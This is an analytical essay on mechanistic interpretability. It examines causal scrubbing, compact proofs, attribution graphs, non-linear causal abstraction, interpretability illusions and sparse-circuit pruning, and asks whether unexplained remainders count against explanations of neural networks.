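Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron has to serve several unrelated features, which then interfere with each other. Redwood's researchers give a very small example. A network with one neuron has to approximate ax₁² + bx₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages zero. It computes

(cx₁ + dx₂)² + e = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂ + e

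The two squares help it to approximate the target. The product 2cdx₁x₂ is interference, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with the target.

Suppose a researcher hypothesises that the network computes the two squares and that the product is an accident. Causal scrubbing then replaces the product with its value on another random input. Individual outputs change, but the average squared error does not, because the new product is as large on average as the old one and just as unrelated to the target. If another part of the network had been correcting for the interference, the swap would have disrupted the correction and increased the error.

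This suggests telling the two apart by swapping the remainder's values between inputs. The remainder is noise, relative to a metric, if the swap leaves that metric unchanged. If the metric changes, the remainder had an effect that depended on the input, and the explanation has missed it.

The result still depends on how the researcher writes the network down. She could split the product into two halves, cdx₁x₂ + cdx₁x₂, without changing what the network computes. If she then resamples each half from a different input, the halves partly cancel and the noise variance drops by half. The scrubbed network now does better than the real one, and the hypothesis scores more than 100%.

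### What a partial score measures

A share of a behaviour can't exceed 100%, and it shouldn't depend on the baseline. Redwood's researchers used shuffled answers as the baseline for the parenthesis checker because they wanted to explain why the network produces its particular outputs. If the baseline had been a program that uses only the frequency of balanced strings, the same scrubbed network would have scored about −110% instead of 72%.

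The score also compares averages, which can match even when the individual outputs differ. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on tiny programs whose workings were known. One program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. To test the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, causal scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another list. A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which cancels the mistake, and a quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, which makes the answer off by 4. Otherwise the number stays the same and the answer is still off by 2. The average error is therefore 2, as it was before the replacement, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

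This can happen only because the program makes mistakes. In another test, the program added four digits correctly, and the researchers tried all 24 orders of addition as hypotheses. The loss was higher for hypotheses that had more of the order wrong. When the original loss is zero, every changed answer raises it, so no improvements can offset the damage. Language models never predict text perfectly, so improvements and damage can always cancel to some extent.

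Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs, input by input, would expose the false hypothesis about the last number. Redwood's researchers preferred to compare average losses, because an input-by-input comparison would also require explaining noise. It would make the hypothesis about the two squares look bad, for example, even though that hypothesis correctly explains how the network achieves its loss. Critics reply that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter a great deal on another.

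The two sides are explaining different behaviours. The last number in the list is irrelevant to the program's average error but relevant to its answers, since resampling that number changes half of them. A rule like Sullivan's tolerates failure on a small share of cases, so anyone applying it needs to know how many cases fail. They can't work this out from the average error, so they have to look at individual inputs, as *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends.

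In a comment on Redwood Research's original post, Buck Shlegeris admitted that he didn't know what scores of around 20% or 50% meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. With lower scores, he thought researchers had to treat explanations as partially correct and decide how to measure partial correctness and weigh it against other virtues. The researchers acknowledged in the post that they were inconsistent on this point, because their method is very strict about which swaps it allows, yet they were willing to accept hypotheses that preserved performance only roughly.

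Shlegeris later suggested treating the test as a check on a prediction that the swaps a hypothesis allows will leave the average unchanged. If the average changes, the prediction was wrong and, strictly speaking, so is the hypothesis. On this reading, a score of 72% measures how badly the prediction missed, and doesn't mean that 72% of the hypothesis is true. Nor is a perfect score proof, since a false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction.

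### A perfect score that misleads

Suppose *s* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network has to output *s*. Components P and Q each output *s*, component R outputs −*s*, and the network adds the three outputs. A researcher explains the behaviour using P alone and calls Q and R unimportant.

To test this, we keep P and take the values of Q and R from other inputs. If both come from one input, where *s* has the value *s*′, the total is s + s′ − s′ = s, which is exactly right. If they come from two inputs, with values *s*′ and *s*″, the total is s + s′ − s″. Half the time *s*′ and *s*″ are equal and there is no error. Otherwise the output is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the mean squared error is 2. Shuffling the right answers also gives a mean squared error of 2, so with that baseline the scores are as follows:

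| Source of Q and R | Mean squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One shared input | 0 | 100% |
| Two separate inputs | 2 | 0% |

Redwood's algorithm uses one shared input for all the unimportant components that feed into the same node, so that the result doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether the researcher draws a layer of attention heads as one component or as twelve. With this default, the explanation scores 100%. Comparing outputs instead of losses wouldn't help, because the output is right every time. An explanation that kept only Q would score the same.

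Q and R together contribute nothing, but each affects the output. Setting Q to zero makes the output zero on every input, and setting R to zero doubles it. The output follows from what P does only if we add that Q and R cancel, so a complete explanation has to mention them. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small raise the same problem.

### An adversary who adds detail

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary, a person or a program, make the hypothesis more specific. The test then runs on a combined hypothesis that preserves everything either side considers important.

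In the example, the adversary could add that Q carries *s*. The test must then preserve Q as well as P, so only R takes its value from another input. The total is 2s − s′, the mean squared error is 2, and the score drops from 100% to 0%. The researcher can restore the score by adding R, but her explanation then includes all three components and makes the cancellation visible.

In this stricter sense, the remainder is irrelevant only if no further detail about it would change the result much. Sullivan's elimination rule is similarly strict because it covers every subset of the omitted features.

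An adversary who can only add detail still misses some errors. In the program that adds 2 by mistake, the true hypothesis also gives an average error of 2, so adding the last number to the false hypothesis doesn't change the average error. Shlegeris and others discussed a harsher test, which uses the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. If we always swap in +1, the average error rises to 3 and the false hypothesis fails. However, a worst case may give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

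A more serious problem is that the adversary may want to rewrite the network as an equivalent computation with a different graph. Sometimes that graph cannot be combined with the researcher's, and Redwood's researchers had no solution for this. They also suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They compared interpretability to reasoning in which a later argument can overturn an earlier one. Unexplained behaviour can therefore be called irrelevant only provisionally, even after an adversary has failed to show that it matters.

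### Proofs that assume the worst

A researcher can assume the worst about everything an explanation leaves out, instead of searching for what might be wrong with it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs. They had trained the models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They aimed to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy using as little computation as possible.

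The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the list.

Understanding the model makes a shorter proof possible. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check only the lists with at most three different numbers and extend the result to the rest by worst-case reasoning. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call it cubic. Their sub-cubic proofs use more of the interpretation and check even less.

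| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Best sub-cubic proof listed here | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. There was also suggestive evidence that a more faithful understanding gave a better guarantee for proofs of the same length.

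Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the model to whatever values would harm its accuracy most. This would expose the omission in the example with P, Q and R. If the proof assumes only that Q and R each output +1 or −1, it has to cover the case where both oppose P and the output is −*s*, so it can't guarantee that the model gets any answer right.

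Pessimal ablation penalises real noise just as heavily. Each model also has a direct path from the last number in the list to the output, which bypasses the head and has a negligible effect on performance. One short proof simplified this path and used only a standard matrix decomposition to bound the resulting error. It guaranteed an accuracy of just 0.0003%. A more careful treatment of the error raised this to 63.3%. The model's actual accuracy was the same in both cases, so the difference between 63.3% and 99.92% does not measure how much of its behaviour is unexplained.

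The difficulty grows with the number of unexplained parts. If 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1 at random, their total is typically about 1 but could be as much as 10. If the right answer leads by 3, an experiment will find very few mistakes, while a proof has to allow for a mistake on every input. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless, because the researcher sees no pattern that would show how they combine. They identify the compounding of these errors as a key obstacle to the method.

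A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one could mean either that the explanation omits a mechanism or that it omits only harmless noise whose worst case is very unlikely.

### Keeping the remainder in the graph

Anthropic's researchers include the unexplained part of a model's computation in their explanation and label it as error. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how they build attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to one output token. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are active on few inputs and often correspond to something a person can recognise. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

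Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model with the best transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors at each layer can also compound.

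To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model at every layer. If *y* is what the real MLPs output on that prompt and *ŷ* is the transcoder's imitation, they write

y = ŷ + (y − ŷ)

and add the difference back in as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on that prompt. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly, but it would do so however poor the transcoder was. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it might still use different mechanisms.

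Redwood's researchers sometimes split an MLP's output in the same way. They then test the hypothesis that the error term is unimportant by resampling it and measuring the loss. An attribution graph instead keeps the error at its true value. It shows how much an error node contributes to later features and to the output, but not where the error came from, because no arrows lead into the node.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces "the behavior explained" by 20%. The remaining 80% describes what pruning kept from a graph in which some of the influence may already have come from error nodes, so it isn't the share of the model's behaviour that somebody understands. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands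 of connections, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoting the right letter, while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. A small contribution in the graph is therefore weak evidence that a word is irrelevant.

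They checked their graphs by changing features in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and on the output. The results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. These experiments also held the attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't show what "National" does.

### Whether the remainder counts against an explanation

Of these methods, compact proofs come closest to meeting Strevens's requirements. The behaviour, an accuracy of at least 95.3%, follows from a simplified description of the network and a loose statement that the remainder stays within certain limits. The proof doesn't depend on the remainder being noise. Strevens would still not accept every proof of a model's accuracy as a good explanation, because the brute-force proof entails the accuracy without identifying any difference-makers.

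He could not accept a causal scrubbing score of 86% in the same way. Unless the researcher set a tolerance in advance that covers the remaining 14%, her explanation leaves out something that affects the loss.

On the causal abstraction view, the remainder is the distance between what the high-level model predicts and what the network does. An attribution graph reduces this distance to zero on one prompt by adding error nodes, but it treats those nodes as unaffected by anything earlier in the network. If a researcher changes an early feature, the graph predicts that later errors will stay the same, but in the network they may change. A graph that matches the network exactly on a prompt can therefore still mispredict the effect of an intervention.

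A pragmatist can leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained, but she needs to know what kind of cases the unexplained part affects. If she wants to know how the model formed the acronym "DAG", an explanation that mentions only the three words and their letters may be enough, even if error nodes contributed a fair amount. But if she suspects that a rare phrase makes the model behave badly, she can't ignore even a small unexplained part, because it could contain the mechanism that responds to the phrase.

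## Whether a simplified explanation predicts new cases

A description can match a network on every input and intervention a researcher tries and still not help predict what the network will do in new cases. Causal abstraction is especially prone to this problem because the researcher chooses how to map the network's states to an algorithm's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this choice is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any suitable network that solves it.

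### What the theorem assumes

The map in question is a reversible redescription of the activations at each layer, after which the researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. The interventions are interchanges, so they only insert values that some input, or some earlier interchange, could produce. Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
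- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the rest of the network to give it.
- The network is big enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

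They prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but rarely seems to in practice. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, so strictly speaking the theorem is about an idealised network.

### How the proof works

Suppose the algorithm compares two pairs of objects, and its variable B₁ records whether the first pair matches. We can build a map for one layer as follows:

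1. Replace each state the layer can reach with a list of code numbers, chosen so that any one number in the list identifies the whole state. Real numbers are so plentiful that we never run out of codes.
2. Assign one of these coordinates to B₁. Since the coordinate identifies the input, we can look up whether that input's first pair matches.
3. Now copy this coordinate from the run on input 17 into the run on input 5. One coordinate points to input 17 and the others to input 5, which never happens in an ordinary run. We are therefore free to decide which activations this combination stands for.
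4. Work out what the algorithm would answer if B₁ came from input 17 and everything else from input 5. Then pick activations that make the remaining layers give that answer. Very similar activations give the same answer, so there are always unused ones to pick.

The network's output now matches the algorithm's after every interchange, but only because we computed the algorithm's answers and built them into the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not whether anyone could learn it from limited examples or use it on new inputs.

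### Matching untrained networks

They then tried to learn such maps and compared three kinds. The simplest uses the neurons as they are. The second rotates the activations, as distributed alignment search does. The third passes the activations through a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch them in complicated ways.

One experiment used a small network that compares two pairs of vectors. With rotations, the network matched the pair-comparing algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores the results of the two comparisons. With the non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which gave no evidence of where those results are stored.

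Another experiment compared two algorithms that always give the same answer, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)". With rotations, the second algorithm fitted the trained network better, especially in the later layers, where accuracy for the first fell to nearly 50%. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly.

The most surprising results came from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the pair-comparing task, the most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models of four sizes on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy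 on untrained models of all four sizes.

An untrained model does not implement this algorithm. If both inputs in an interchange are the same, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong. The fifth assumption therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply to these models. But no one could tell this from the 100% alone.

In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. The most useful check replaced these with new names. Even a complex map could then no longer match the algorithm to an untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, a non-linear map still gave a perfect match and a rotation gave a fairly good one.

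Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only rotations assumes that the network stores information linearly, which may be false, but one who allows any map can match almost anything and has no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. On the indirect-object task, rotations followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress more closely than complex maps, which scored nearly 100% throughout training. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

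### Triviality arguments about computation

Philosophers met this problem before language models existed. According to an early theory, a physical system runs a program if we can map the system's states to the program's so that the steps of one match the steps of the other. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this makes running a program trivial.

Suppose a rock in the sun passes through four slightly different states in four seconds, and a simple machine alternates between states A and B. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock goes through the machine's states in the right order, though nobody would say it computes anything.

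One reply is that the labels cover only what did happen, not what the rock would have done if the machine had started in B. David Chalmers therefore ruled out the rock by requiring that the program's state have several components, that each component correspond to a part of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the program specifies.

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument because it gets around requirements like these. The map in the proof gets both the ordinary runs and the effects of the interchanges right, which the labels on the rock couldn't do.

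### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and keep their definition of implementation. They see no reason to deny that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map in the proof provides, at least in principle, the control and the answers to what-if questions that Woodward asks for. Someone could also require the map to be "natural", but would have to defend that requirement on grounds other than control.

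They deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. If we cared only about one unchanging network on a fixed list of inputs, they think such a map would be nearly all we could want. But researchers see only a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to know about the rest, and they may also want to know how the model will behave after further training. Most tasks, such as summarising a text, also have no complete list of cases.

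Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. Suppose we explain her success by saying that she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If she fails at that task, she was not judging sameness in general, and our explanation was wrong or too broad.

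A network can only pass this kind of test if it handles new inputs with the same internal variables it used for old ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore look for variables that are native to how the network works. The codes in the proof are far from native, because we made them up one state at a time. A researcher who had done this for a thousand inputs would have no rule for the next one. A rotation, once found, applies to any activations. This is one reason to prefer linear maps, though networks may also have nonlinear native variables.

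Their claim that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary maps, even with reversible networks, is true of only one of the algorithms, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. For this algorithm, accuracy stayed at about 50% on the test set, although a map trained on 1,000 examples fitted those examples almost perfectly. The maps learned for the other algorithms worked on held-out data. Researchers therefore can't assume that false matches will be too hard to find, and have to make their tests different enough from the training data, as the test with new names was.

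Strevens could object to these maps without mentioning prediction, because they violate his cohesion requirement. In the proof, "B₁ is 1" can cover activations that have nothing in common except their entry in a table. On his view, it would be a long list of difference-makers rather than a single one.

### A rotation can mislead too

Limiting the map to rotations does not remove every false match. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and others showed in 2024 that copying activations along a chosen direction can change a model's behaviour by switching on a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the feature the researcher meant to change. Makelov's group called this an interpretability illusion.

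A network with three hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, which reaches it through h₃. The value of h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't.

We can describe the first two neurons by their sum, s = h₁ + h₂, and their difference, d = h₁ − h₂. Apart from scale, this is a rotation. When x is 1, s and d are both 1, and when x is 5, they are both 5. Copying s from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run makes s 5 and leaves d at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

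The interchange works for any two inputs because it combines a neuron that carries x without affecting the output and a second neuron that does affect it but carries no information. Its success could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores x in s and reads it from there. Copying h₃ alone would have had the same effect by the route the network normally uses.

In a published reply, Wu and others argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they are illusions depends on what we mean by a cause. The example lends some support to the second point. In the new variables, the output is

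y = s − d + h₃

so changing s while holding d fixed really does change the output. In ordinary runs s and d are equal and cancel out. Someone who follows Woodward could call s a cause for this reason. Someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its output will say that s and d contribute nothing together, and leave both out.

On ordinary inputs, s and h₃ are always equal, so testing on those inputs can't show which makes the better explanation, but further training might. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so training could erase h₁ without making the network any worse. Both s and d would then be zero on every input, and copying s would do nothing. But the network can't lose h₃ unless something else replaces its function, so h₃ is the better choice if an explanation is meant to stay true after more training.

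### Predicting when a model will be right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's internal variables helps to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks: indirect-object identification, judging whether a price lies in a given range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction.

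The researchers made two unfamiliar versions of each task by changing details that should not matter, such as the currency of the prices or the wording of the sentences. They deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Rephrasing the indirect-object sentences, for instance, cut it from 98% to 71%.

The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether an internal variable they have already located with distributed alignment search still works on a new input. In the indirect-object task, the variable records whether the answer is the first name or the second. The researchers copy its value from the run on the new sentence into runs on several familiar sentences that the model gets right. If the value means "second", the model should now answer with the second name in each familiar sentence. The more reliably it does so, the more likely they consider its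 answer to the new sentence to be right.

They compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a linear probe on activations at the last token of the prompt, regardless of what those activations do. The table gives AUROC scores for four of the ten unfamiliar settings, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence, it shows the best of the four versions they tried.

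| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple choice, with a distracting addition | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.955, ahead of counterfactual simulation's 0.907. The probe had learned a pattern that correlated with correct answers in dollars, but the correlation mostly disappeared when the format changed. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings.

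The advantage of counterfactual simulation depends on how much researchers already know about the mechanism. It was almost perfect on the indirect-object task, which they understand well. On familiar multiple-choice questions it scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because questions on law and algebra share little except their format, so the known algorithm is very incomplete. The results also depended on how answers were scored. With the new currency format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 when the researchers extracted the answer from the model's text, but only 0.624 when they compared the first few tokens.

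These results are good evidence that variables found on familiar inputs can still matter on unfamiliar ones, but they don't show that the algorithm alone predicts what the model will do. An algorithm that always finds the right name predicts that the model will still answer correctly when the sentence is rephrased, but the model got 29% of the rephrased cases wrong. To predict which ones, the researchers had to run the model on each new sentence and inspect its activations. Even then, they predicted only whether an answer was right, not which wrong answer the model would give.

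Wang and colleagues came closer to predicting from the explanation itself when they used their circuit to construct sentences that would confuse the model. But those sentences also produced an attention pattern that their analysis didn't cover, so a circuit can predict the direction of a change on new prompts without fully explaining how the model handles them.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether variables that pass intervention tests are better predictors. In general they were, but this relation no longer held as interchange intervention accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong effects on the answer but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the better predictor when two candidates have similar intervention scores.

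### Whether this concedes the pragmatic view

If a good explanation has to predict, somebody must decide what it should predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this and say that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of their users. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Their view is close to the pluralism of Williams and colleagues.

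People's aims determine which new cases an explanation has to cover. Someone who will only ever ask about prices in dollars needs less from it than someone who must also handle lira. But whether the variable located on dollar prices also works on lira doesn't depend on what either of them prefers. A defender of causal relevance concedes little by accepting that aims matter here, because she can treat the range of new cases as part of the question, as she does with the metric and the tolerance for error.

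Explanation requires more than prediction. Strevens's European horn predicts perfectly that the Asian troops will assemble, but doesn't explain why they do. A model's confidence can likewise predict that its answer is right without explaining how it found the answer. Prediction on new inputs is useful for testing a causal claim that interventions already support, but it can't replace that support.

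The pragmatist's argument is stronger when the simpler of two explanations is less accurate on the cases tested so far but predicts new ones better. This could be true of the network that Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine, which wrongly classifies one pair of different objects as a match. If further training would remove this error, the plain algorithm predicts the network's later behaviour better than one that includes the exception. A researcher who wants to know what the network is learning to do can leave the exception out, though it is needed to explain the current error.

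## Tests that distinguish minimal idealisation from useful abstraction

A researcher who leaves an attention head out of an explanation may think that the head makes no difference to the model's behaviour, or only that her purpose doesn't require including it. Different results would refute these two claims, so experiments can help to distinguish them. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability researchers to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. Lin and Liu recommend that every paper making a causal claim test at least one of its assumptions and say how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

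### Six tests

Suppose the researcher has fixed the inputs, the metric and the amount of error she will accept. In the table, "no change" means no change larger than the accepted error.

| Test | If the explanation omits only irrelevant parts | What is tolerable if it is only useful |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the omitted parts, singly and together | No change, whichever parts she restores | A change that doesn't spoil the intended use |
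| Change the ablation | The same parts are irrelevant under every ablation that tests the same claim | Success only under the ablation that suits the use |
| Resample the omitted parts jointly and separately | No change either way | Damage from separate resampling, if the use never separates the parts |
| Repeat the search with other seeds and data | The same parts, or substitutes that play the same role | Different parts each time, if each set does the job |
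| Try new inputs of the same kind | The omitted parts still make no difference | Failure on inputs that the user will never meet |
| Keep the behaviour fixed and change the purpose | The same difference-makers | A different description |

The right-hand column lists only what a pragmatist can tolerate. Somebody has to use an explanation successfully to show that it is useful, so one that fails the tests in the middle column may be neither minimal nor useful.

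Restoring parts both singly and together guards against cancellation and redundancy. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports an extreme case of redundancy in circuits built from transcoder features. Most features had no effect when ablated singly. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in one model and 255 in another, so a search that relied on single ablations had to rank the rest at random.

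Researchers have published versions of most of these tests. Wang and colleagues removed sets of heads, Miller and colleagues varied the ablation, Méloux and colleagues looked for alternative circuits, and Huang and colleagues tried new inputs. Redwood's researchers discussed joint and separate resampling when they chose a default, but using the gap between the two as a test is a proposal, as is the purpose test. The predictions in the table are inferences from the two views, which philosophers developed for science in general.

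### Changing only the purpose

An explanation may fail one of the first five tests because the researcher deliberately left out something relevant, but also because she searched badly or picked a misleading ablation. If it passes, she may have found every difference-maker or only a convenient simplification that happens to be accurate. The sixth test distinguishes the two views better because it varies only what they disagree about.

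Two hypothetical teams study how GPT-2 small picks the right name. They use the same sentences, metric, tolerance and components. One wants a smaller model that can still do the task, and the other wants to stop GPT-2 small from doing it. Each team lists the heads that make a difference, then writes the description that best serves its purpose. Only the second team's description has to mention the backup name movers.

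A defender of causal relevance can accept both descriptions, but the two lists should match. Strevens might leave the backup heads off both lists and Woodward might include them on both, but neither could include them on only one. If a team says a head makes no difference and then has to restore it when the team's purpose changes, the original omission depended on the purpose.

The test needs some controls:

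- The organisers should fix the question, including the tolerance, before they assign the purposes.
- Several teams should work on each purpose, because even teams with the same purpose may find different circuits. The result counts against causal relevance only if lists differ more between purposes than within them.

Sullivan separates the purpose of an idealisation, such as understanding a decision or contesting it, from the rules for evaluating it. A researcher can therefore change the purpose without changing the rules.

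Agreement between the lists would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since the same simplification can serve two purposes. A pragmatist could also rightly object that the controls exclude most of what she cares about, because researchers normally choose the components and the tolerance partly to suit their purposes. The test can only show whether purpose still affects what researchers count as irrelevant after they have settled on the question.

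### How OpenAI built and pruned its sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, typically over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

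They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. To find a circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a place where a component reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An optimiser then adjusted the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over the training text. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

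At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models (ordinary models without forced zeros). In one task, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP computes one number that signals a quotation mark and another that signals which kind. A head in layer 10 uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

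By construction, each circuit is sufficient for its task when everything else stays at its average. Gao and colleagues also tested necessity by ablating only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. Ablating a circuit doesn't always remove a behaviour completely. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a different kind of sparse model, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at once. They found 11 neurons that reproduce 95% of the probability the model gives to "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. When they switched off those 11, the model still gave "eat" about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons could partly support the answer.

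Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models that yield these clean circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

To connect their results to dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. They picked a node in the sparse model that records the kind of quotation mark, changed its value and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that a node in the sparse model can help to control the dense one, but not that the dense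 model has the same small circuit.

Individual neurons in a dense model are unlikely to match individual neurons in a sparse one. When Korznikov and colleagues trained dense layers to imitate their sparse ones, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons.

### The sparse circuits under the tests

Gao and colleagues mean-ablated all the omitted nodes together, and the circuits passed, though they did not test restoring the nodes piece by piece. They also report that the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and that early results suggested even resampling the omitted nodes was a much harder test than mean ablation. The behaviour therefore may not require the omitted nodes to have their usual values, but it can depend on them not taking certain other values.

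They acknowledge that replacing activations with their average can put the network in an unusual state, but they defend mean ablation because this should hurt performance far more often than it helps. They also found mean ablation stricter in one respect than patching between matched prompts. In a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the nodes that copy the name.

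The defence would be stronger if Gao and colleagues had chosen the ablated nodes at random, because an optimiser that searches many combinations can find the rare ones that help. Drori (2026) demonstrated this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using his own sparse models trained on simple stories. The original task was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced it with a nonsensical task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so a larger circuit is something of a warning sign, but a small and accurate circuit can evidently perform a task that the model has no reason to have learned.

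A commenter on Drori's post suggests that this happens because, in a large network, an optimiser can ablate a set of nodes that each matter but whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The commenter proposes ablating random subsets of the omitted nodes, or subsets that an adversary chooses. This would be a demanding version of the first test. The adversary would have to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on particular inputs.

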